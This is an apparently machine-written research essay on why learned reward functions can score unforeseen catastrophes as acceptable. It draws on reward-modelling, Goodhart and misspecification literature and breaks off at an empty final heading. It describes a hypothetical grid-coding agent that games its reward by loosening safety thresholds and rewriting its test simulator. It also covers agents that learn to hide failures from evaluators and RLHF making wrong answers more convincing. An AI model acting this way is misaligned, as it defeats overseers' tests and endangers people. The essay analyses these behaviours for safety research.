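# Unforeseen catastrophes that a learned reward function does not mark as bad, and what they do to safety guarantees

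## What a learned reward function can and cannot mark as bad

A reward function scores what an AI system does or brings about, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores high. For most useful tasks, nobody knows how to write down the right function, so developers usually fit one to human judgements, often combined with automatic scores such as passed tests. A learned reward function steers a system away from an outcome only by scoring that outcome low. If an outcome is terrible but nobody thought of it, the function may well score it as acceptable, and then nothing in the training objective discourages it.

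Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe an imaginary coding agent that a utility company uses to develop and maintain its energy grid software. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, and outages fall. It also modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. Every score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Marklund et al. liken this case to recent reports of agents that edited unit tests to raise their benchmark results.

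For example, suppose the grid has 40 outages a year, 30 of them protective shutdowns, and the reward subtracts one point per outage. Loosening the thresholds raises the yearly score from −40 to about −10. Suppose it also raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic blackout from one in a million to one in a hundred, and that the company's engineers, if they thought it through, would judge such a blackout to be as bad as 100,000 ordinary outages. By their standard, the expected value of a year drops from about −40 to about −1,010. But the reward counts the blackout as one more outage, so even a year with a blackout scores −11, far better than any year before the change.

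### Outcomes, policies and two rewards

An outcome is the whole course of events that follows from an agent's actions, in as much detail as anyone cares about. For the grid agent, that means years of sensor readings, code changes, and lights staying on or going out. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The agent picks a policy, and the environment then produces each possible outcome with some probability.

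The true reward scores outcomes as the designers would on full reflection. Nobody ever has a complete version of it. The engineers' view that one blackout is as bad as 100,000 outages is a fragment, and they would supply it only if someone thought to ask. The learned reward, also called a proxy, is the function that developers fit to human judgements or other data and use in place of the true reward. If ρ(o | π) is the probability of outcome o under policy π, r̂ is the learned reward and r* is the true reward, then a very capable agent chooses the policy that maximises the sum of ρ(o | π) × r̂(o) over all outcomes. The policy's actual value to the designers is the sum of ρ(o | π) × r*(o), which uses the same probabilities but different scores.

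### Fitting a reward and then optimising against it

The usual recipe has two steps: learn what to achieve, then learn how to achieve it. That is how Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, put it. A year earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had shown that the recipe works with large neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the clip they preferred. A network learned to predict those picks under the rule

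P(A preferred to B) = exp(r̂(A)) / (exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B)))

where r̂(A) is the total score of clip A. Equal totals predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts that people pick A 73% of the time, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. Only differences enter the formula, so the comparisons never fix a zero point, and no score means "bad" on its own. Alongside this, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, trained the agent to collect as much predicted reward as possible. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand.

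Developers train language models in much the same way, with written answers in place of clips. They train the model on demonstrations, ask people to compare its answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and optimise the model against that reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems that use this method. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely do this in a single pass in production, and they keep revising the preference data and the reward models. For mathematics and code, much of the reward now comes from automatic checks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend,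 is a problem there too.

Comparisons determine the scores of the things people compared and of sufficiently similar things. The network still returns a number for everything else, but that number depends on how the network happens to generalise, and it looks no different from one based on thousands of judgements. Christiano and his co-authors saw a mild version of this problem in the game Pong. When they gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, the fitted function captured part of the true score, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the agent learns. This works well for Pong, where anyone can see that the agent isn't scoring. But operators who compared monthly reports from the grid would probably prefer the months with few outages and clean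 test results, and a function fitted to their choices would then reward the loosened thresholds again.

### Four cells

Any outcome falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is truly bad and whether the learned reward function scores it as bad. The grid gives an example of each.

| | Scored as bad | Scored as acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly very bad | A year of constant, damaging outages across a city | A year of few outages that ends in a grid-wide blackout |
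| Truly acceptable | A year of frequent protective shutdowns and no damage | A year of few outages with the safety thresholds intact |

The subject here is the top right cell, where outcomes are truly very bad but scored as acceptable. An unforeseen catastrophe is an outcome in that cell that the designers did not anticipate. Since only differences in score matter, "acceptable" means scoring about as well as the agent's alternatives, or better. "Very bad" excludes ordinary breakage, such as a robot knocking over a vase. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use that example of a harmful but hardly catastrophic event in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where they also offer a formal definition.

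Errors in the bottom left cell make a system too cautious, but on the power grid they do more damage than that. The reward penalises harmless protective shutdowns, so the system can increase its reward by eliminating them.

Once somebody has noticed a particular catastrophe, moving it into the top left cell is usually easy. The company could add a large penalty for touching the thresholds. Marklund and colleagues accept this in their discussion of the grid and say that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Amodei, Olah and colleagues made a similar point about a power grid ten years earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They thought that hard-coding against every failure was unlikely to be feasible for an agent that runs a power grid. Engineers can hard-code a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets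 too close to the ground, because only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know them all. Regular updates to the reward have the same limit as hard-coding, because they fix only what reviewers have seen or imagined, and a reviewer of the grid sees the number of outages falling.

### Other ways to black out a grid

Three other failures can end in the same blackout, but they need different remedies.

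In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal anyway. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that knew the order, so following the partner worked. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward. The reward function correctly marked this outcome as bad, which puts it in the top left cell of the table, and a more accurate reward would have changed nothing. More varied training can help. In another of their experiments, agents trained on 25-step episodes of a game kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters, while agents trained on 100-step episodes went after apples, as intended.

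An exploration accident happens while a system is still learning what its actions do. Amodei and his co-authors imagine an office-cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The reward function may give the result a suitably low score, but the robot learns this only by doing it. Letting the system practice in a simulator, or limiting its experiments to situations it can recover from, addresses the problem without changing the reward.

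*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Its proposed remedies include restricting access and monitoring users. The imagined grid doesn't fit this definition, because nobody wants a blackout and the agent is doing what its reward favours.

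The DeepMind paper also distinguishes misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. Its example of a mistake is an agent that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. An unforeseen catastrophe can be either. The coding agent may or may not know that looser thresholds invite a blackout, but it would loosen them in either case because its reward counts a blackout as one outage. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, including testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. That seems reasonable as long as the agent cannot tamper with the tests, but the grid agent did so by rewriting the simulator.

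### What a guarantee about reward covers

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, the probability or expected size of harm stays below a stated bound. If the proof measures harm with a learned function, it guarantees only that the system will probably do well on the function its developers fitted.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, prove such a guarantee for language models. They fit two functions to human comparisons, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. After training a candidate model, they score its answers to held-out prompts with the cost function and compute an upper confidence limit on the average cost. If the limit is low enough, the procedure returns the model; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". They prove that the chance of returning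 a model whose expected cost is above the permitted level is at most δ, which the user chooses. In 30 trials on a small model with δ set to 0.1, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. The proof assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is a fair approximation with many prompts, and that prompts in deployment resemble those in training.

This protects against mistaking good luck on a small sample for safety. But "unsafe" in the theorem means a high expected value of the fitted cost function. If that function gave every answer the same low cost, every model would pass the test and the theorem would still be true. The team also had GPT-4, which was not part of the procedure, compare answers to 100 new prompts. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the final model 85% of the time over the one trained only on demonstrations. That is some evidence that the cost function tracks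 ordinary harm, though GPT-4 is also a learned judge and may well miss the same things.

A proof about the learned reward function limits actual harm only if it also assumes a bound on the gap between learned and true reward. Suppose the two differ by at most ε on every outcome. Expected reward is an average over outcomes, so the two expected rewards also differ by at most ε, whatever the policy. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, uses this step in one of its proofs. So if expected learned reward is at least v, expected true reward is at least v − ε. On the made-up figures, a year with a blackout scores −11 and is truly worth −100,010, so ε is 99,999. A proof that the agent earns at least −11 on average would therefore show that the true average is at least −100,010. That bound is correct but useless, because a blackout every year would satisfy it.

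The argument requires only that the average amount by which the learned reward overrates outcomes stay small, with each outcome weighted by its probability under the agent's policy. The learned reward need not agree with the true reward on every outcome, because an outcome that the agent never brings about can have any score, and underrating a good outcome hides no harm. With the thresholds intact, the blackout has a probability of one in a million, so overrating it by 99,999 points adds about 0.1 to the average. With the thresholds loosened, the same error adds about 1,000. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the agent's policy makes the blackout much more likely in the second.

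So a bound on learned reward becomes a bound on harm only if the learned and true rewards agree in every situation the agent reaches. Leike and colleagues list a similar condition as an assumption, that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They also argue that a suitable reward function exists whenever well-aligned behaviour is possible, which is probably right. But developers can measure accuracy only on the data they have. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit. It bounds what a developer loses by optimising against a corrected judge instead of the true reward. Apart from a factor for optimisation pressure (how hard the system searches for high scores), the bound is the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that experts labelled, multiplied by a density ratio. This ratio is how many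 times more likely an output can become after optimisation than it was when the developers drew outputs to label. If optimisation makes an output common that was almost never drawn for labelling, the ratio is very large, and the bound can be loose even when the measured error is small. In the grid example, logs from before the agent's arrival would contain no days with the thresholds loosened, so accuracy measured on those logs would not cover that case.

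## How a catastrophic outcome comes to be scored as acceptable

A learned reward function can score a grid with loosened thresholds as acceptable because its training data included no such grid, or because the function has no term for the part of the world where the harm happens. Sometimes the people giving feedback couldn't see the harm and labelled the outcome a success.

### Outcomes nobody compared

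Developers fit the function by making people's recorded picks as probable as possible under the rule given earlier. This amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from the statisticians who described the model in 1952:

loss = average of −log σ(r̂(picked) − r̂(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A comparison adds little to the loss if the chosen option already scores higher than the other (0.05 when it is three points ahead) and a lot if it scores lower (3.05 when it is three points behind).

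In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) rewrote this loss to show which scores it constrains. Apart from constants, the loss is a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between people's actual choice frequencies and those the fitted function predicts. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so a pair that never appears has weight zero. Suppose people compare monthly reports A and B, pick A 73% of the time, and never see report C. The loss is lowest when A scores one point higher than B, and it is the same whether C scores −100,000 or +100,000.

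Because a neural network computes all scores with shared parameters, fitting the scores of A and B also changes the score of C, but only by extrapolation. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that in reward learning generally, scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. So even if operators had ranked short blackouts above long ones, that ranking would not place either below a quiet month.

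Pukdee and his co-authors measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two candidate reward functions, the amount they disagree on the compared pairs is divided by the amount they disagree on the outcomes where developers will use the function. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio, and the bound on the fitted function's error grows as one over connectivity. If two candidates agree on every compared pair but disagree about blackouts, connectivity is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

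The effect shows up even on ordinary chat data. The team fitted reward functions to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four. The function fitted to that dataset ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, while two fitted to safety-focused datasets ranked 74.0% and 74.8% correctly. Testing each function only on held-out comparisons from its own dataset would not reveal such a gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a model with high held-out accuracy can still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

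How a reward model scores outcomes outside its comparisons depends partly on the language model it was built from. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Models built for much the same purpose ranked the answers very differently, and they tended to overrate common tokens. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced part of the difference to the starting model. One developer had used the same preference data to build reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". In the team's own training runs, it took roughly 100,000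 comparisons before Llama and Gemma versions scored words about achievement and relationships similarly, and versions built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. There is no reason to expect more data of the same kind to close the gap for an outcome that no comparison covers.

Unfamiliar inputs don't usually score high. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, fed random strings of tokens to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The strings averaged −3.42, against +17.48 for answers by GPT-5. The researchers then trained a language model to raise the score, using a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary to turn its output into gibberish. All 800 outputs they evaluated scored higher than GPT-5's answers, with an average of +43.78. This gibberish is harmless, but it shows that a reward function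 can score some inputs far from its training data much higher than good answers, and that random sampling can miss them. Which inputs get these high scores differs from model to model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), one leading model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to nonsense in the middle of a long text, and a third to text without punctuation.

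### Features the reward leaves out

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, write a person's valuation of an outcome as a weighted sum over features, which are the things the person cares about:

value(outcome) = Σ (amount of the feature in the outcome) × (how much the person likes the feature)

A reward function that lacks a feature effectively gives it zero weight, so two outcomes that differ only in that feature get the same score. The grid agent's reward has terms for outages and test results but none for the safety margin, so it scores a grid with a wide margin the same as an otherwise identical grid with none. Loosening the thresholds reduces both outages and the margin, but only outages affect the score, so the reward favours any reduction in outages, however much margin is lost. The next section, on optimisation, covers theorems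 on incomplete rewards that show how far this trade can go.

A learned function can have this gap even when its network could represent the feature. If every report the operators compared came from a grid with its thresholds intact, the thresholds never varied within a pair, so any weight on them fits the data equally well. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example she admits sounds like science fiction. A system learns to reward happiness as users experience it, which works well in training. Years later, new science makes it possible to build glasses that make the world look wonderful without improving it. Training never included such glasses, so the reward doesn't penalise them.

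Dragan also describes features that are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. A little persuasion can help an assistant steer someone towards a sensible choice, so evaluators approve of it and the learned reward function gives it a positive weight. If two units of persuasion earned two points in training, a linear reward function gives 50 points for 50 units, even though no evaluator ever saw that much.

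### Harm that evaluators label as good

In the cases so far, the labels were correct for the outcomes they covered. Evaluators can also label a harmful outcome as good, and then more data only makes the fitted function more reliably wrong. Lang and Forré describe an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be grasping it, so the evaluators approved.

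*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of error mathematically. In its model, the evaluator sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened, and favours the option with the higher expected value under that belief. The standard method of fitting a reward function assumes people see everything, so it recovers this expected value instead of the true reward. In the paper's example, an agent installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. An empty log could mean the agent never tried to install the software, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If evaluators think hiding is unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide its failures.

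In the grid example, suppose the operators compare an honest year of 40 outages, worth −40, with a quiet year of 10. On the earlier figures, the quiet year is worth about −10 if the thresholds are intact and −1,010 if they have been loosened. An operator who gives tampering a probability of p values the quiet year at −10 − 1,000p, and therefore prefers it whenever p is below 3%.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where events fully determine what evaluators observe. They compare a policy that is optimal for the evaluators' score but not for the true reward with one that is optimal for the true reward but not for the score. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads people to overestimate it more and looks better to them. In overjustification, it earns a lower true reward while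 reducing how much people underestimate it, as when an agent fills the log with details the user would rather not have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a related effect with real evaluators. Human experts judged answers to reading questions and programming tasks, which a computer could check for correctness, and training on human feedback made the wrong answers more convincing.

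One remedy is to model what the evaluator believed. If developers know that a person thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the approval to grasping. But Lang and colleagues show that, even with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited comparisons, the feedback may leave the reward ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons fix only an average value for the two cases. A reward function can therefore fit the data perfectly while giving an enormous score to success with suppressed errors. In the team's experiments, small simulated agents trained with the belief model reached the best policy in three of four cases. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, taken across all observations, span every combination of features that can occur. That condition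 fails if a harm can occur that no observation brings to the evaluator's mind.

Evaluators can also observe everything and still misjudge its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with a chatbot that knew which products met their requirements. Half used one trained on immediate feedback from a simulated customer. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 just after deciding, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase did what they needed, and their regret rate was 64%. The other half used a chatbot trained on feedback that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome. They rated it 3.69 just after deciding and 3.71 after learning how their purchase turned out, and their regret rate was 23%.

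Hindsight helps a lot with common disappointments but less with rare catastrophes. Suppose operators repeatedly compare loosening the thresholds with leaving them alone, each time after watching one simulated year, and a blackout occurs in 1% of the years with loosened thresholds. They pick the loosened thresholds in 99% of comparisons. A function that scores the code change will then put it ahead by log 99, or about 4.6 points, because the comparisons record how often people prefer an option, not how strongly.

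#### Wrong assumptions about the people giving feedback

The fit also depends on an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is that they are noisily rational, which means that the better an option is, the more likely they are to take it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead and so heads for a nearby reward without seeing a better one further off. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did more damage than the irrationality itself. Mistakes about which options people had can be worse still. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the system takes the person's choice for the worst available and updates towards the opposite of the true reward.

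In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that, for tasks with continuous actions, a person can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition with constant c, they show that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour, so better models of people tighten the bound in proportion. Their simulations and data from human players of a lunar landing game supported the view that better models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards. But the proof of this bound also assumes that the data single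 out one reward function, and missing data and omitted features make that assumption false.

### Forbidding one failure at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that when a developer penalises a known bad outcome, the system will tend to find a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin to humans. It turns to cocaine, and then to designing a drug that the programmers haven't penalised. They ban all forced drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine for the job, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements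 for heroin. After one more patch it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. Eventually it is too capable for anyone to edit, and it considers altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

A penalty lowers the scores of only the outcomes it describes. Heroin scored well because it produced a large gain in measured happiness, and similar outcomes produce that gain too, so the best remaining option is often one that falls just outside the penalty's description. If the grid company penalised any change to the thresholds, the agent could recalibrate the sensors so that their readings never reached the thresholds.

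The argument applies only when the system is searching for ways to achieve a goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list the alternatives, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check every other square. Chess is too complex to list, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching it. Where all three conditions hold, a list of prohibitions shows only that the listed outcomes score low, not how any others score.

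Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning from comparisons described earlier, replied on the same page that reasonable people were unlikely to build a system of this kind. He thought a design that maximises a crude goal minus some ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed", and he expected developers to avoid maximising anything explicitly defined. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the details. They disagreed about which systems people will build, but there is now some evidence on the separate question of whether a penalty has to be so narrow.

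### Whether a learned concept of harm covers the whole family

A learned reward function might generalise from labelled examples, just as a person who sees heroin and cocaine marked as bad doesn't need a separate label for the next drug. Yudkowsky, writing before large language models, considered this and thought that a set of labelled examples was unlikely to cover all the dimensions of what people value. Dragan says that about ten years ago she worried that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards, because it had no way of knowing that people care about such things. By 2024, she noted, Gemini could answer correctly when asked about this case. She now worries that developers cannot reliably get this knowledge into the reward. When she asked a model for a yes or no with an explanation, it refused to make people merely believe they were happy, but it agreed when she asked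 for only a yes or no.

The best measurement so far supports the idea of a general concept, but it also shows how easily the concept can shift. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested the same Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish. They used 799 pairs of answers in eight areas of advice, including medicine, law and home safety. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice of similar length, and the model scored the sound advice higher every time. They then retrained the model on 1,000 pairs from medicine or finance alone, with the labels reversed. After that, it scored the harmful advice higher in 86.0% or 97.3% of pairs from the seven other areas, depending on the training area. Its overall RewardBench 2 score fell by only about five points, from 83.8.

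So a thousand labels in one area can change the scores of a whole family of harms, and the reply to Yudkowsky depends on roughly this effect. But the effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the retrained versions scored the harmful answer higher in only 17% and 37% of pairs. Even when the researchers taught the model to favour the politer of two sound medical answers, it began to score harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the 799 pairs, and the average lead of sound advice shrank from 37 points to 3. A company that patches its reward function with new comparisons might therefore weaken it elsewhere.

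Somebody could also describe and label every harm in these pairs. The Skywork developers had trained their model on 26 million comparisons, which probably included many similar cases. Other studies find weaker transfer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains reward models on labels from weaker models. One method did very well on its own safety data but transferred negatively to another safety dataset. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could pick the response that best fitted a particular user's preferences, which is a test of taste more than of harm. The best model picked correctly 49.27% of the time.

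The closest test to the grid agent's case is *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps. In 430 of them, a fault builds up towards serious harm without any attacker. Off-the-shelf guard models, which are separate classifiers that flag unsafe behaviour, did poorly on these records. Guard models are not reward models, but a reward model that scores a long run has the same problem if each step looks ordinary by itself.

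## Why optimisation reaches the errors and low average error guarantees little

A reward function that scores a disaster as acceptable does harm only when something brings the disaster about, and catastrophes of this kind come from agents that are good at finding high scores. Marklund and colleagues note that a coding agent acting at random on the energy grid would probably cause only small disruptions, because even writing a code change that the engineers accept takes considerable skill. Tampering with the thresholds and the simulator takes much more skill.

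A competent agent can reach an unforeseen catastrophe by two routes. Sometimes the reward function wrongly scores the harmful outcome above every alternative, and the agent works to bring it about. The model whose gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers took this route, though the gibberish was harmless. In other cases the function scores the harm as roughly neutral, and the harm is a by-product of something that scores well. The blackout is a by-product of loosening the thresholds, and the agent loses one point for the blackout but gains about 30 for the loosening. This route doesn't require any of the high scores to be wrong, since a year with few outages really is a good year if everything else stays the same.

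### Seeking out errors

Suppose an agent has three options, all truly worth zero. It estimates the value of each with an independent error that follows a bell curve, averages zero and has a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if the agent picks that option, it gets on average 0.85 points less than it expected. Picking the highest estimate favours options that are truly good, but it also favours options whose errors happen to be positive. This effect is also known as the winner's curse. The EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the example from *The Optimizer's Curse* by Smith and Winkler (2006).

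The shortfall grows with the number of options. The highest of ten such estimates averages 1.54, and the highest of a thousand averages 3.24. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original simulations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an exact formula for how much of an option's apparent advantage is real when true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves. If V is the variance of the true values and W the variance of the errors, the real fraction is V / (V + W) on average. With equal variances, an option that scores four points above the mean is expected to be two points above it. Under these assumptions, a harder search still finds better options, and the only harm is that they turn out less good than their scores suggested.

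That changes if the errors are larger for unfamiliar options. Suppose the agent considers some familiar options, truly worth 0 with a typical error of 1 point, and equally many unfamiliar ones, truly worth −100 with a typical error of 50 points. With ten of each, the highest score averages about 1.5 among the familiar options and −23 among the unfamiliar ones, and the agent picks a familiar option roughly four times in five. With a thousand of each, the highest scores average about 3 for familiar options and 62 for unfamiliar ones, and the agent almost always picks an option worth −100. The agent chooses worse only because it considers more options, since the reward function is as accurate as before.

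Choosing an option with one estimate and checking it with another from separate data works in the three-option example, because the fresh estimate averages zero. But Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this check can fail when the estimates come from fitted models. Most fitting methods pull a model's estimates towards a default wherever data is sparse, which causes little error on the existing data. Two models fitted to separate halves of the data therefore tend to make the same mistakes in the same sparse regions, and a new policy may operate largely in those regions. The researchers simulated matching refugees to cities in a world where no policy could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation method, used in 53 of 55 surveyed papers, reported employment gains of around 60%. Two reward functions fitted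 to separate halves of the grid operators' comparisons would likewise both rate the loosened thresholds as acceptable.

#### Why the highest score tends to lie at an extreme

If someone has ten hours to split between a task worth three points an hour and another worth two, the best plan spends all ten on the first. Whenever a score is a weighted sum and the limits are also linear, some corner of the set of allowed options has the highest score. This holds in standard reinforcement learning problems, where expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains on geometric grounds why optimising an imperfect reward past some point reduces the true reward, and derives a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this drop.

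Arbital's *Edge instantiation* names this tendency and argues that it holds far beyond weighted sums. Its main example is Bill Hibbard's early proposal to use pictures of smiling people to train an AI to make humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. The number of faces is highest when each one is as small as possible, so maximising the number also pushes the size to an extreme that nobody had in mind. A weaker system could not build these faces, so its best option would be to make people happy, and its designers would see nothing wrong.

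Capping the score does not necessarily help. Suppose an agent earns 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water earns nothing, but the agent can raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep pouring in case something goes wrong, and they flood the room. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success might avoid this, but flooding the room also qualifies, and the agent could choose it if the part that proposes plans ranks them by some other standard, such as how little disk space they need.

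This argument applies more strongly the more widely a system searches. A language model that picks the best of sixteen ordinary answers won't find anything like a molecular smiley face. But a system that searches widely is likely to reach extremes, where training data tends to be thinnest and errors largest.

### Harm as a by-product

Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the more general observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push unconstrained aspects to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for rewards that leave something out.

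They describe the world by the amounts of L things that a person values. The person's utility rises with each amount, but the amounts compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each amount. Each amount has a minimum. A robot's reward rises with some of the amounts and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually, and its reward either reaches its maximum or rises without limit.

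In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers reward only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no amount can go below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

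| | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers gain, because the robot trades things they have plenty of for things they lack. The reward keeps rising after that, but the trades begin to harm them. The zeros in the last row follow from a theorem. If the process settles, every amount the reward omits is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded amount, and score higher.

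A loss of six points of utility is small, but the main theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. It requires that, for every level of utility, however low, the possible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. This means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If this condition holds, then whatever the reward omits, full optimisation ends below the chosen level, provided that some omitted amount can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

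Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. It holds whenever utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, an extra unit of anything always costs at least some fixed amount, and the benefit per unit of cost keeps falling towards zero as the amount grows. But if two things always trade one for one and the person values them equally, the robot can exchange one for the other forever without doing any harm. The safety margin on a power grid is surely a case of diminishing returns, because operators can trim a wide margin slightly at almost no risk, while giving up the last of it may bring down the grid.

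The result assumes only that the reward ends up as high as possible, so it holds for any optimisation algorithm but gives no timescale. In the table, a robot that stops midway leaves everyone better off. The result also depends on real competition, because the robot has no reason to lower an omitted amount if doing so frees nothing it can use.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. If the robot keeps every amount the reward omits constant, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a gain in utility. Alternatively, the person can keep revising the reward so that it always covers what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough and lowers an omitted amount only to raise a rewarded one. If the robot might waste resources, the person can guarantee nothing better than the result of switching it off at once. Revision handles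 values that people know about but can't fit into a single reward, but it can't cover a harm that nobody has noticed.

### What a low average error certifies

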